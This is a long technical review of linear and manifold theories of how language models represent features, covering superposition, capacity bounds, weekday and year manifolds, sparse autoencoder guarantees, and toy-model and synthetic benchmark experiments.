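# Linear and manifold theories of neural network features: why they work on toy data and are hard to apply to large models

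## Features, directions and manifolds: the ideas the theory uses

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Those numbers come without labels, so researchers need a theory of how they encode concepts such as the language of a text, the mood of a sentence or a day of the week. In the leading theory, each concept corresponds to a direction in a space of many dimensions, and the network represents a text by adding up the directions of the concepts present in it. A newer version replaces some of the directions with curves and surfaces, called manifolds. Both versions do well on small networks and artificial data, but applying either to the whole of a large language model has proved much harder.

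### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. Just as three numbers give the coordinates of a point in ordinary space, four thousand numbers give the coordinates of a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, where lengths, angles and directions can be defined in the same way.

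Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose most important activation is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each token, the stream starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, which gives it weighted sums of the stream's numbers. It then does its computation on those sums and adds the result back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

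The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead of asking what the seventeenth number stands for. Layers add their outputs to the stream, but this doesn't imply that the stream is a sum of concepts, since each layer's output can be a complicated function of what it read.

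### Three claims inside one hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents. Suppose a tiny network has activations of only two numbers and represents two features, whether a text is about cats and whether it is happy. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this pair as their illustration; the numbers here are invented. Let the cat direction be (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation

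2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

A later layer can compute the strength of "cat" as a weighted sum of the two numbers. Using the cat direction as the weights gives 2.6, which is too high because the happy direction has a component along the cat direction. The weights (1, −0.75) give the correct value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, because they are at right angles to the happy direction, so happiness adds nothing to the sum. The cat and happy directions do not have to be at right angles to each other.

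The idea behind this example goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, brought the phrase into wide use, and they defined a linear representation by a sum of the same form as the one above. Three claims sit inside that picture, and they can come apart:

- Features are one-dimensional. Each has a single direction, and the only thing that varies is how far along it the activation goes.
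- Features add up. The activation for several features together is the sum of the contributions each would make alone.
- Linear functions can read features out. Some weighted sum of the activation's numbers returns the strength of a feature, at least roughly.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later conceded in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had conflated one-dimensionality with addition. He thought addition was much more fundamental, along with the related property that doubling a feature's intensity doubles its contribution. In his view, most interpretability methods would need little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions, but if features do not add, "it's back to the drawing board". He was less sure about linear readout, which he suggested as a possible extra criterion. Garg and colleagues have since formally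 distinguished linear readout from addition and proved that readout is the more demanding requirement.

### Superposition

A third feature in the same two-dimensional network shows why. Suppose the network also represents whether the text is a question, and spaces the three directions evenly: cat at (1, 0), happy at (−0.5, 0.87) and question at (−0.5, −0.87). When only cat is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes both false readings. When cat and happy are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule picks out the right two features but at half their true strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is the same result as for a text with none of the features.

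No choice of weights would fix this, because reading out three independent features exactly with a linear map takes three dimensions. The features still add perfectly, but a linear readout now has errors, and their size depends on how many features are active at once.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to explain why single neurons in language models so often respond to several unrelated things, and they showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements. Superposition works better in high dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly, and if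 features are sparse, meaning that any given text involves a small fraction of them, the interference rarely accumulates.

### How much the hypothesis covers

The linear representation hypothesis can be about all features or only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that the literature seldom treats the hypothesis as something that evidence could refute. One good counterexample would refute the strong version, that a network represents all its features as directions. Examples of the weak version, that it represents some of them that way, are easy to find, but finding one for sentiment is no evidence about another feature or another model.

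Their remedy is to tie every claim to a particular model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Changing the definition alone can change the result. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear readouts for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while readouts for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the colours might well have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law, which seems about right for the strong version.

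### Days of the week on a circle

The values of some concepts do not fit on a line. If a network placed Monday to Sunday at 1 to 7 along a single direction, Sunday would be as far from Monday as possible, although the two days are neighbours. A circle avoids this problem. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), equally close to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this in two real language models.

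The circle contradicts the claim that features are one-dimensional, but features can still be added together. If a third dimension represents "this is a question", with direction (0, 0, 1), the activation for "Is it Tuesday?" is (0.62, 0.78, 1). Linear readout also still works for some facts. The weights (1, 0, 0) return 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a cut-off at 0.8 detects Mondays whether or not the text is a question. Each of the other days can be detected in the same way with its own weights. No weighted sum can return the day's number in the week, because readings along any direction rise and fall again on the way round the circle. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, states the general rule that the shape of a manifold determines which facts about the concept a linear readout can recover.

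Numbers have a natural order, but language models represent them on curved manifolds. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) starts from a finding by Hindupur and colleagues that models still compare numbers along straight directions. Similarly, the steps of a spiral staircase follow a curve, but height alone is enough to put them in order. The paper suggests that the straight direction may serve comparison, while the rest of the curve may help the model tell individual numbers apart.

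Researchers agree on the geometry of circular representations but disagree about whether to call them linear, because they differ on whether the definition should require a feature to be one-dimensional. Lee and colleagues count these representations as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Engels and colleagues regard the circles they found as linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

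A circle is more than two ordinary features, one for each axis of its plane, according to a test proposed by Engels and colleagues. They call a feature reducible if shifting and rotating its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as might happen if each breed of dog had its own direction. A circle can't be split this way. If its first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, and rotating the axes does not remove the dependence. Olah's note adds that seven points, one for each day of the week, do not by themselves make a curve, but if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous shape.

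### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

In Modell's general definition, a concept is a space of possible values, such as a line for time, a circle for the day of the week, or a plane or sphere for location. The network maps each value to a point in activation space, with different values going to different points and nearby values to nearby points. These points form a curve, loop or surface called the representation manifold.

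A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. For a circle this is one, because the angle is enough. A manifold's embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it, which is two for a circle.

The gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension can be much wider. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) notes earlier observations that manifolds in language models curve more, and fill more dimensions, than the concept seems to need. Olah suspected that the extra bends separate neighbouring points, which are hard to tell apart because their directions are nearly parallel. If a hundred years are placed evenly round one circle, the cosine similarity of adjacent years is 0.998, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. If each year also has a position on a second circle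 of the same size, in two further dimensions, and the years go round that circle ten times as fast, the similarity falls to about 0.90. The manifold is still a closed curve with intrinsic dimension one, but its embedding dimension has risen from two to four.

Researchers usually look at a manifold by using principal component analysis to plot the two or three dimensions in which the activations vary most. Olah warned that even when this plot shows a clean curve, the remaining dimensions may be essential to the geometry rather than noise.

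### The additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, combine curved concepts and addition in a model they call the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the concepts i in S.

Here x is the activation and S is the set of concepts present in the input, a small fraction of those the network represents. For each concept i in S, mᵢ is a position on that concept's manifold (such as "Tuesday") and fᵢ maps that position into activation space. "Is it Tuesday?" was a sum of this kind with two terms. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line starting at zero), each term is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, and the equation reduces to the linear representation hypothesis, which is therefore a special case of the manifold theory.

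Superposition carries over as well. If concept i needs an embedding dimension of kᵢ, it arises once the kᵢ add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. Ten thousand concepts needing three dimensions each would have to share the four thousand dimensions of a mid-sized model. (Modell uses the word more loosely, for any representation in which concepts combine by addition.)

Bhalla and colleagues use the equation as a case precise enough to reason about, and do not claim that real networks obey it. They write in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They and others observe that activations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, but the strict mathematical definition of a manifold, which requires smoothness, is a working assumption. Whether real representations meet it is an open problem.

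At the start, researchers can observe only x in this equation. They don't know how many concepts there are, which ones are present in a given text, which subspaces the concepts occupy, or what shapes lie inside those subspaces.

### Sparse autoencoders and the direction picture

The standard tool for this problem is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large set of directions and tries to rebuild each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Bhalla and colleagues write the objective that training minimises as

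‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW).

The rows of D are the learned directions, each of length 1, and the list z gives how much of each direction to add. The SAE computes z by applying the weights W to the activation and setting negative results to zero (ReLU). Each entry of z, together with its direction, is called a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. The first term of the objective is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. R(z) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, or, in some designs, a hard limit on the number of active latents. λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

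This design assumes that features are directions. Each latent can contribute only a multiple of one fixed direction, so if concepts are sparse, additive and one-dimensional, the ideal SAE has one latent for each concept. The ideal set of latents for the weekday circle is less obvious. Three latents spaced evenly round its plane could rebuild every day, but most days would need two of them active together. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, could rebuild every day with only one active. The penalty counts only the latents active on an input, not the total number in the SAE, so it favours the seven. The resulting SAE would have separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and the other days, with nothing to mark them as parts of one circle.

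This does not prove that SAEs fail on manifolds, because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must have preserved their geometry somewhere in its latents. They worry that the geometry may not be organised in a form that anyone can find, since the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to keep the parts of one shape together.

### Three senses of "scaling"

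People who ask whether the theory "scales" may mean any of three things, and progress on one does not necessarily advance the others.

One difficulty is scaling to larger models. A result about GPT-2 may not hold for a model a thousand times its size, or even for one of the same size trained on different data. Lee and colleagues compare this unfavourably with physics, where the universe does not change while researchers gather evidence about it.

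Another difficulty is scaling from one known concept to all concepts. Researchers who study weekdays know the seven values beforehand and can write sentences containing each one. No such list exists for most of what a model represents. By 2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco's neighbourhoods. The underlying model could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, for which the SAE had found no features. Olah guessed from such gaps that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

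Finally, describing a shape is not enough to explain behaviour. A clean circle in a plot of activations shows that they carry information about the day of the week, but not whether later layers use the circle or which part of it they use. Similarly, a model might represent numbers along a curve but compare two of them by their positions along a straight line. A perfect description of the curve could then leave out how the model makes the comparison.

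## What the mathematical results guarantee, and under what assumptions

### How many features fit in one layer

With three features in two dimensions, a linear readout made large errors as soon as several features were active. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to keep such errors small. They suppose that a network has m features, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and that no text involves more than k of them. The features add up exactly. Every feature also has a probe, a fixed set of weights, and the weighted sum must return the feature's strength to within an error ε for every possible combination of k features. They proved that the number of dimensions must be at least of the order of

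(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

and need be no more than of the order of

k² × log m.

Both expressions leave out constant factors that depend on ε, and the lower bound holds only if m is larger than 5k³/ε². The required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions. It grows much faster with the number of features active at once, and doubling that number requires roughly four times as many dimensions.

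Non-linear decoding needs fewer dimensions than linear decoding. In compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, on the order of k × log(m/k) dimensions are enough for k active features out of m, so doubling the number of active features only about doubles the dimensions needed. Many lists of feature strengths could produce the same activation, and the decoder finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This recovers the strengths exactly, but a neuron in the next layer computes a single weighted sum and can't carry out such a search.

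Garg and colleagues prove the upper bound by choosing the features' directions at random. With about (4/μ²) × log m dimensions, every pair of directions can have a cosine below μ. They set μ to ε/k and use each feature's own direction as its probe. Each active feature then disturbs another feature's reading by less than ε/k, so k of them together disturb it by less than ε.

The lower bound must hold for every choice of directions and probes. The proof uses a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature's direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others measure interference. Because the directions and probes have d dimensions, the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any group of roughly m/4k features contains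 a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to have this much interference from 2k different features. At least k of those features shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so a text containing exactly those k features produces an error above the limit.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe does not help it detect whether a feature is present. If the ReLU's output separates texts with the feature from texts without it, so does a threshold on the weighted sum inside the ReLU, and the same lower bound applies. A standard SAE encoder has this form. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, concludes that standard SAEs face the limits of linear decoding, while a transformer, with its many layers, may be able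 to use features packed more densely than an SAE can decode.

The cat and happy directions were not perpendicular, and both features could still be read out exactly. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which all the features' directions point almost the same way and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction. Every readout still works, because a probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. The construction needs long vectors. If all directions and probes have length 1, each probe nearly coincides with its feature's direction, and different features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Researchers have been unsure whether an SAE's weights W or its learned directions D give the features' true directions. On this account, a feature has both a probe, which corresponds to W, and a direction, which corresponds to D.

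### Worst cases and typical cases

The k² comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of features, including the one that interferes most. Vompa drops that requirement. He fixes the set of active features, draws all the directions at random and asks how often the readout fails. Without noise, an error below ε has a probability of at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ).

This grows in proportion to k rather than k². For a million features in 4,096 dimensions with an error limit of 0.5, the random construction of Garg and colleagues guarantees only 4 active features, while Vompa's formula allows 26 with a 1% chance of failure. (Both figures are calculated here from the formulas.) Vompa also ran simulations with 4,096 features, up to 24 of them active, and a refined version of the formula closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare.

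The choice of decoder also matters in typical cases. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features stored in one dimension. Suppose "cat" pushes the number up and "happy" pushes it down. One ReLU can recover "cat" from the positive values, and another can recover "happy" from the negative ones. The ReLUs make errors only when both features are active, so the share of variance they miss shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This is consistent with the finding that a ReLU does not help in the worst case. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds which seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors.

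Where a large language model stands relative to these bounds is hard to say, because nobody knows its m or k, and nobody has proved that its activations are exact sums of feature vectors. Vompa's random directions are also an idealisation, since related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions in a trained network. This similarity can help decoding when the two features occur together, but it may hurt on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". The theorems do establish that superposition on a huge scale is possible in principle.

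These guarantees also cover only storage. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has a limited number of neurons, so it can't read out exponentially many features one by one. Shi and colleagues describe a related result for certain families of logical tasks, where a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

### What distance along a manifold means

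These capacity results treat each feature as a single direction. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied how the shape of a curved representation relates to the concept it represents. They start with the picture of a concept as a set of values mapped continuously to separate points, and add a distance between any two values, such as the time between two years. They also rescale every representation to length 1. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows.

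The continuous mapping is enough to give the manifold the same topology as the concept. A line of years becomes a curve with two ends, and a cycle of dates becomes a closed loop, however much either one bends. The assumption about similarity also fixes lengths. If values at distance s have cosine similarity g(s²), then

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The formula follows from adding up the lengths of short steps. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When s is small, this squared distance is about −2g′(0) × s², so the step has length of about √(−2g′(0)) × s. In the earlier example of a hundred years that go round two circles at different speeds, the loop is about seven times as long as a single circle of the same overall size, but ten years still cover ten times the distance along the loop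 that one year does.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network's manifolds might bend through extra dimensions. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums. A simple arc is enough if that layer needs only a value z, but if it also needs z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ, a path through p + 2 dimensions makes all of them available to weighted sums. This gives a reason why bending would be useful but doesn't prove that training produces it. Modell has since developed the Manifold Probe, a method for measuring such manifolds from labelled examples.

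Tests of the assumptions gave mixed results. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect calendar order (Spearman rank correlation above 0.99). But recent years are farther apart, so distance along the curve is not proportional to the number of years. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), distances between the new values had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97 without any such change. The fit for colours was weaker.

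The logarithm may well reflect how GPT-2 represents time, but choosing a new distance after the obvious one has failed is a weak test, because some distance will fit nearly any smooth curve. Modell and colleagues call their approach "clearly not scalable", because someone must first propose a distance for each concept, and it is not obvious which distance to propose for emotions. For the text embeddings, they also had to keep only the first few principal components, and they doubted that the discarded ones were mostly noise.

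### Symmetry in text as a source of the shapes

Modell and colleagues assume that similarity varies with distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives a relation of this kind from a model's training text. Its proofs are about word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown how to calculate these lists from a table of how much more often each pair of words appears together than chance would predict.

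Their main assumption is translation symmetry:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between i and j).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of each word on its own, and C is some function of distance. For the months, this means that January and March appear together as often as June and August do, after adjusting for how common each word is.

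A table with this symmetry that also wraps round, as the year does, breaks down mathematically into waves. Apart from an overall scale, the embedding of a month at position x in the year, with x running from −1 to 1, is therefore

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …).

The first two coordinates go round a circle once a year, the next two go round twice, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence on Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months or years. The nth wave then has amplitude aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. The slow waves are the largest, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so the same approach gives an open curve for them.

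A linear probe cannot recover a day's number from a plain circle, but the ripples let it approximate the number, because a weighted sum of many waves can approximate a straight ramp. Karkada and colleagues proved that if the slow waves are the largest, the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a position in time and 1/√r for a position on a map, where r is the number of components the probe uses. This would explain why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates from language models whose representations are curved.

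Karkada and colleagues found in one experiment that the circle does not depend on the months appearing together. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and the months' co-occurrence with those words is enough to place the months on the circle. In a simplified model with many seasonal words, Karkada and colleagues proved that changing the few co-occurrence entries for pairs of months hardly affects the main waves.

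Wikipedia only roughly meets some of the assumptions. Articles about the two world wars put kinks in the curve of years. The basic theorems also assume that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues (the numbers that give the strength and sign of its waves), but the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues replace this with a weaker assumption that fits the data better. Their formulas, fitted to the original table, still predict the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size.

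No theorem covers large language models, so the predicted shapes have only been compared with their activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, the activations for months, years and US states resemble those shapes. But language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place among the other months because it is also a verb. When the prompt makes the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months in Gemma becomes more circular from layer to layer.

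The two theories also conflict at small scales if the exponential fall-off is exact. Under the assumptions of Modell and colleagues, halving the time between two nearby points halves the straight-line distance between their representations. With an exponential fall-off, halving the time divides that distance by only about 1.4, so the measured length of the curve would keep growing as the steps get finer. Keeping only the slow waves removes the conflict, but the manifold's length then depends on how many components a researcher keeps.

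### When a sparse autoencoder is guaranteed to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small fixed group of its latents does all the work. For a manifold with embedding dimension k, there must be a group S* of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold, summing over the latents i in S*.

The group of latents must stay the same along the whole manifold, though their strengths zᵢ may change. If different latents cover different regions, the SAE is tiling the manifold instead.

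Their subspace recovery theorem has three conditions:

- Exactly k of the SAE's latents span the flat subspace that contains the manifold.
- The mutual coherence μ, which is the largest cosine between any two latents' directions (ignoring sign), is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

Under these assumptions, an idealised decoder that uses the SAE's directions captures the manifold with an error of the order of λ. The proof compares two ways of rebuilding the same point, one with the k latents that span the subspace and one with whatever latents the decoder chose. The results differ by at most λ. When coherence is low, very different sets of strengths cannot give nearly the same result, so any latents outside the group can carry only a small total strength, and leaving them out adds little error. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 −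 (2k − 1)μ), so it becomes useless as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

These conditions assume much of what one would like to prove. They require that the right k latents already exist, and the coherence limit rules out tiling because a k-dimensional subspace can't contain more than k directions this far apart. For example, if an SAE has one latent for each day on the weekday circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.62, which is above the limit of 1/3 for a circle. The theorem doesn't apply to that SAE, so it can't be used to predict whether training will lead to capture or to tiling.

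### The coherence limit in an SAE of realistic size

This calculation applies the theorem's condition and is not from the paper. A circle has k = 2, so μ must be below 1/3. A curve that fills six dimensions has k = 6, so μ must be below 1/11, or about 0.091. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But 32,768 directions form 537 million pairs, and the largest cosine among them is about 0.095, so μ is about 0.095. Random directions would easily meet the condition for the circle but just miss it for the six-dimensional curve, because about three pairs would have cosines above 0.091.

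A trained SAE probably does worse than this, since giving several similar latents to one concept puts their directions close together. However, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in standard SAEs trained on vision models, the cosines between latents cluster sharply around zero. Most pairs are therefore nearly perpendicular, but μ depends only on the closest pair. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) criticises mutual coherence for this reason and instead uses the Babel function, which adds up a latent's overlap with a group of others. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is "poorly understood" whether trained SAEs meet conditions of this kind.

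The theorem also covers only a single manifold, whereas a real activation is thought to combine many concepts. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed used around 64 or more latents at a time. For 64 latents together, the same condition would require μ to be below 1/127, or about 0.008. No SAE with 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions can achieve that, because the Welch bound, given in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), implies that some pair of directions must have a cosine of at least 0.0146. The k² in Garg and colleagues' theorem is much the same obstacle. Both guarantees allow for the worst case, in which all the small overlaps add up.

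The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. An SAE that misses it loses the guarantee, but may still capture the manifold.

### The idealised decoder and the trained encoder

Even an SAE that met every condition might not achieve capture in ordinary use, because the theorem replaces its encoder with an idealised decoder that uses orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the latent that best matches the activation, removes what the chosen latents can explain, and repeats on the remainder. A trained SAE instead computes all its latents in one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder made of one linear map and a simple non-linearity can recover every sparse set of strengths when there are more latents than dimensions. Such an encoder may still do well on typical inputs, and some earlier theorems show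 this for encoders that start close to the right directions.

The difference can be large. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with methods that search for the best strengths separately for each input, using artificial data for which compressed sensing guarantees success. The search methods recovered the true strengths almost perfectly, while the SAEs levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 on a score where 1 is perfect. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a search while keeping its directions did not close the gap, so the directions also contributed to it. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem assumes an ideal encoder but uses the trained SAE's directions.

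The idealised decoder can also use negative strengths, which ReLU latents cannot. Two latents with non-negative strengths can only produce points in the wedge of the plane between their directions, so they can't rebuild a circle centred on zero, however low their coherence. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained SAEs capture manifolds despite these differences.

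## Experiments on synthetic data, where the right answer is known

Researchers who generate their own data know every feature in it, so they can compare those features with what a network or an SAE has learned. These experiments give the clearest evidence that training produces superposition, and they let researchers test directly whether SAEs capture manifolds.

### Five features in two dimensions

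The best-known experiments of this kind are those of Elhage and colleagues from 2022. Their toy network takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into fewer dimensions and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, so h is a sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures h along each direction, and b adds a constant to each measurement. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close as possible to x, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important. The experimenters also chose the sparsity. At a sparsity of 90%, each feature is absent from 90% of inputs and has a random strength between 0 and 1 in the rest.

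With five features and two dimensions, what the network learned depended on how sparse the features were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks of this kind never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

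In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If the directions have length 1, the bias b is zero and one feature is present at strength 1, the network's outputs before the ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the 0.31s. A bias of −0.31 would remove those as well, but it would also reduce the correct output to 0.69. If the directions instead have lengths of about 1.2, the values of 1 and 0.31 grow to 1.45 and 0.45, and a bias of −0.45 turns them into exactly 1 and 0.

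This correction is exact only when the feature is at full strength. The bias stays the same when the feature is weaker, so a feature at strength 0.5 is read as 0.28, and one below 0.31 disappears. The trained networks used lengthened directions with only a slight negative bias, presumably as a compromise between removing interference and preserving weak features.

Errors can be much worse when two features are present at once. If two features that are not neighbours are both present at full strength, then with the lengths and bias above, both get a reading of zero, while the absent feature between them gets 0.45. Sparsity makes such inputs rare. Two or more of the five features are present in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity. Elhage and colleagues split the network's expected error by the number of features present and showed that inputs with one feature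 or none dominate as sparsity approaches 100%.

### How far the toy geometry can be trusted

Larger toy networks produced more of these shapes. In a network with 30 dimensions, 400 equally important features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with different shapes in perpendicular subspaces. The arrangements could also change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare one.

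When features tended to occur together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had enough dimensions and placed them side by side if it did not. When dimensions were very scarce, it merged the features into one direction, so anyone looking for two separate features would find only their combination.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably came partly from the toy set-up. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the core results. The Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different when they replaced the ReLU with other activation functions.

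Later experiments used less uniform features or different training. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a toy network had to store 1,000 features of unequal frequency. Nearly all the feature directions had a length close to 0 or 1, so the network either represented a feature or left it out, and it tended to keep the frequent ones. The number it kept depended on weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls it partial representation when a network stores more features than it has dimensions but still omits some, as in the example with two opposite pairs.

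All of these researchers could read the features' directions straight from W, whereas in a language model they would have to search for them.

### Forty-eight manifolds in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark to test this search for curved features. It contains 48 manifolds, six each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of rings), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. The six versions of each type have different proportions. They centred each manifold on zero, rescaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make a sample, they picked four manifolds at random, picked a random point on each, summed the four points and added a tiny amount of noise.

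They trained SAEs on two million of these samples. Each SAE had 512 latents and used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. They tried nine values for that number, from 3 to 25.

The score directly tests whether the SAE meets the definition of capture. For a circle, which has an embedding dimension of two, the procedure picks the two latents whose directions best account for the circle's true contribution to the samples. It then measures how much of that contribution those two latents can reconstruct alone. Because the samples also contain three other manifolds, a high score means that a small group of latents isolates the circle from the others.

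Capture was best in the SAE with about four active latents and got worse in both directions. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes:

- In the capture regime, one small group of latents serves the whole manifold.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region. On a circle, one latent takes over from the next as the angle changes, and a larger manifold needs more latents even if its embedding dimension is the same.
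- In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually from one point to the next. Every region has more latents than it needs, so the total can be ten times the embedding dimension.

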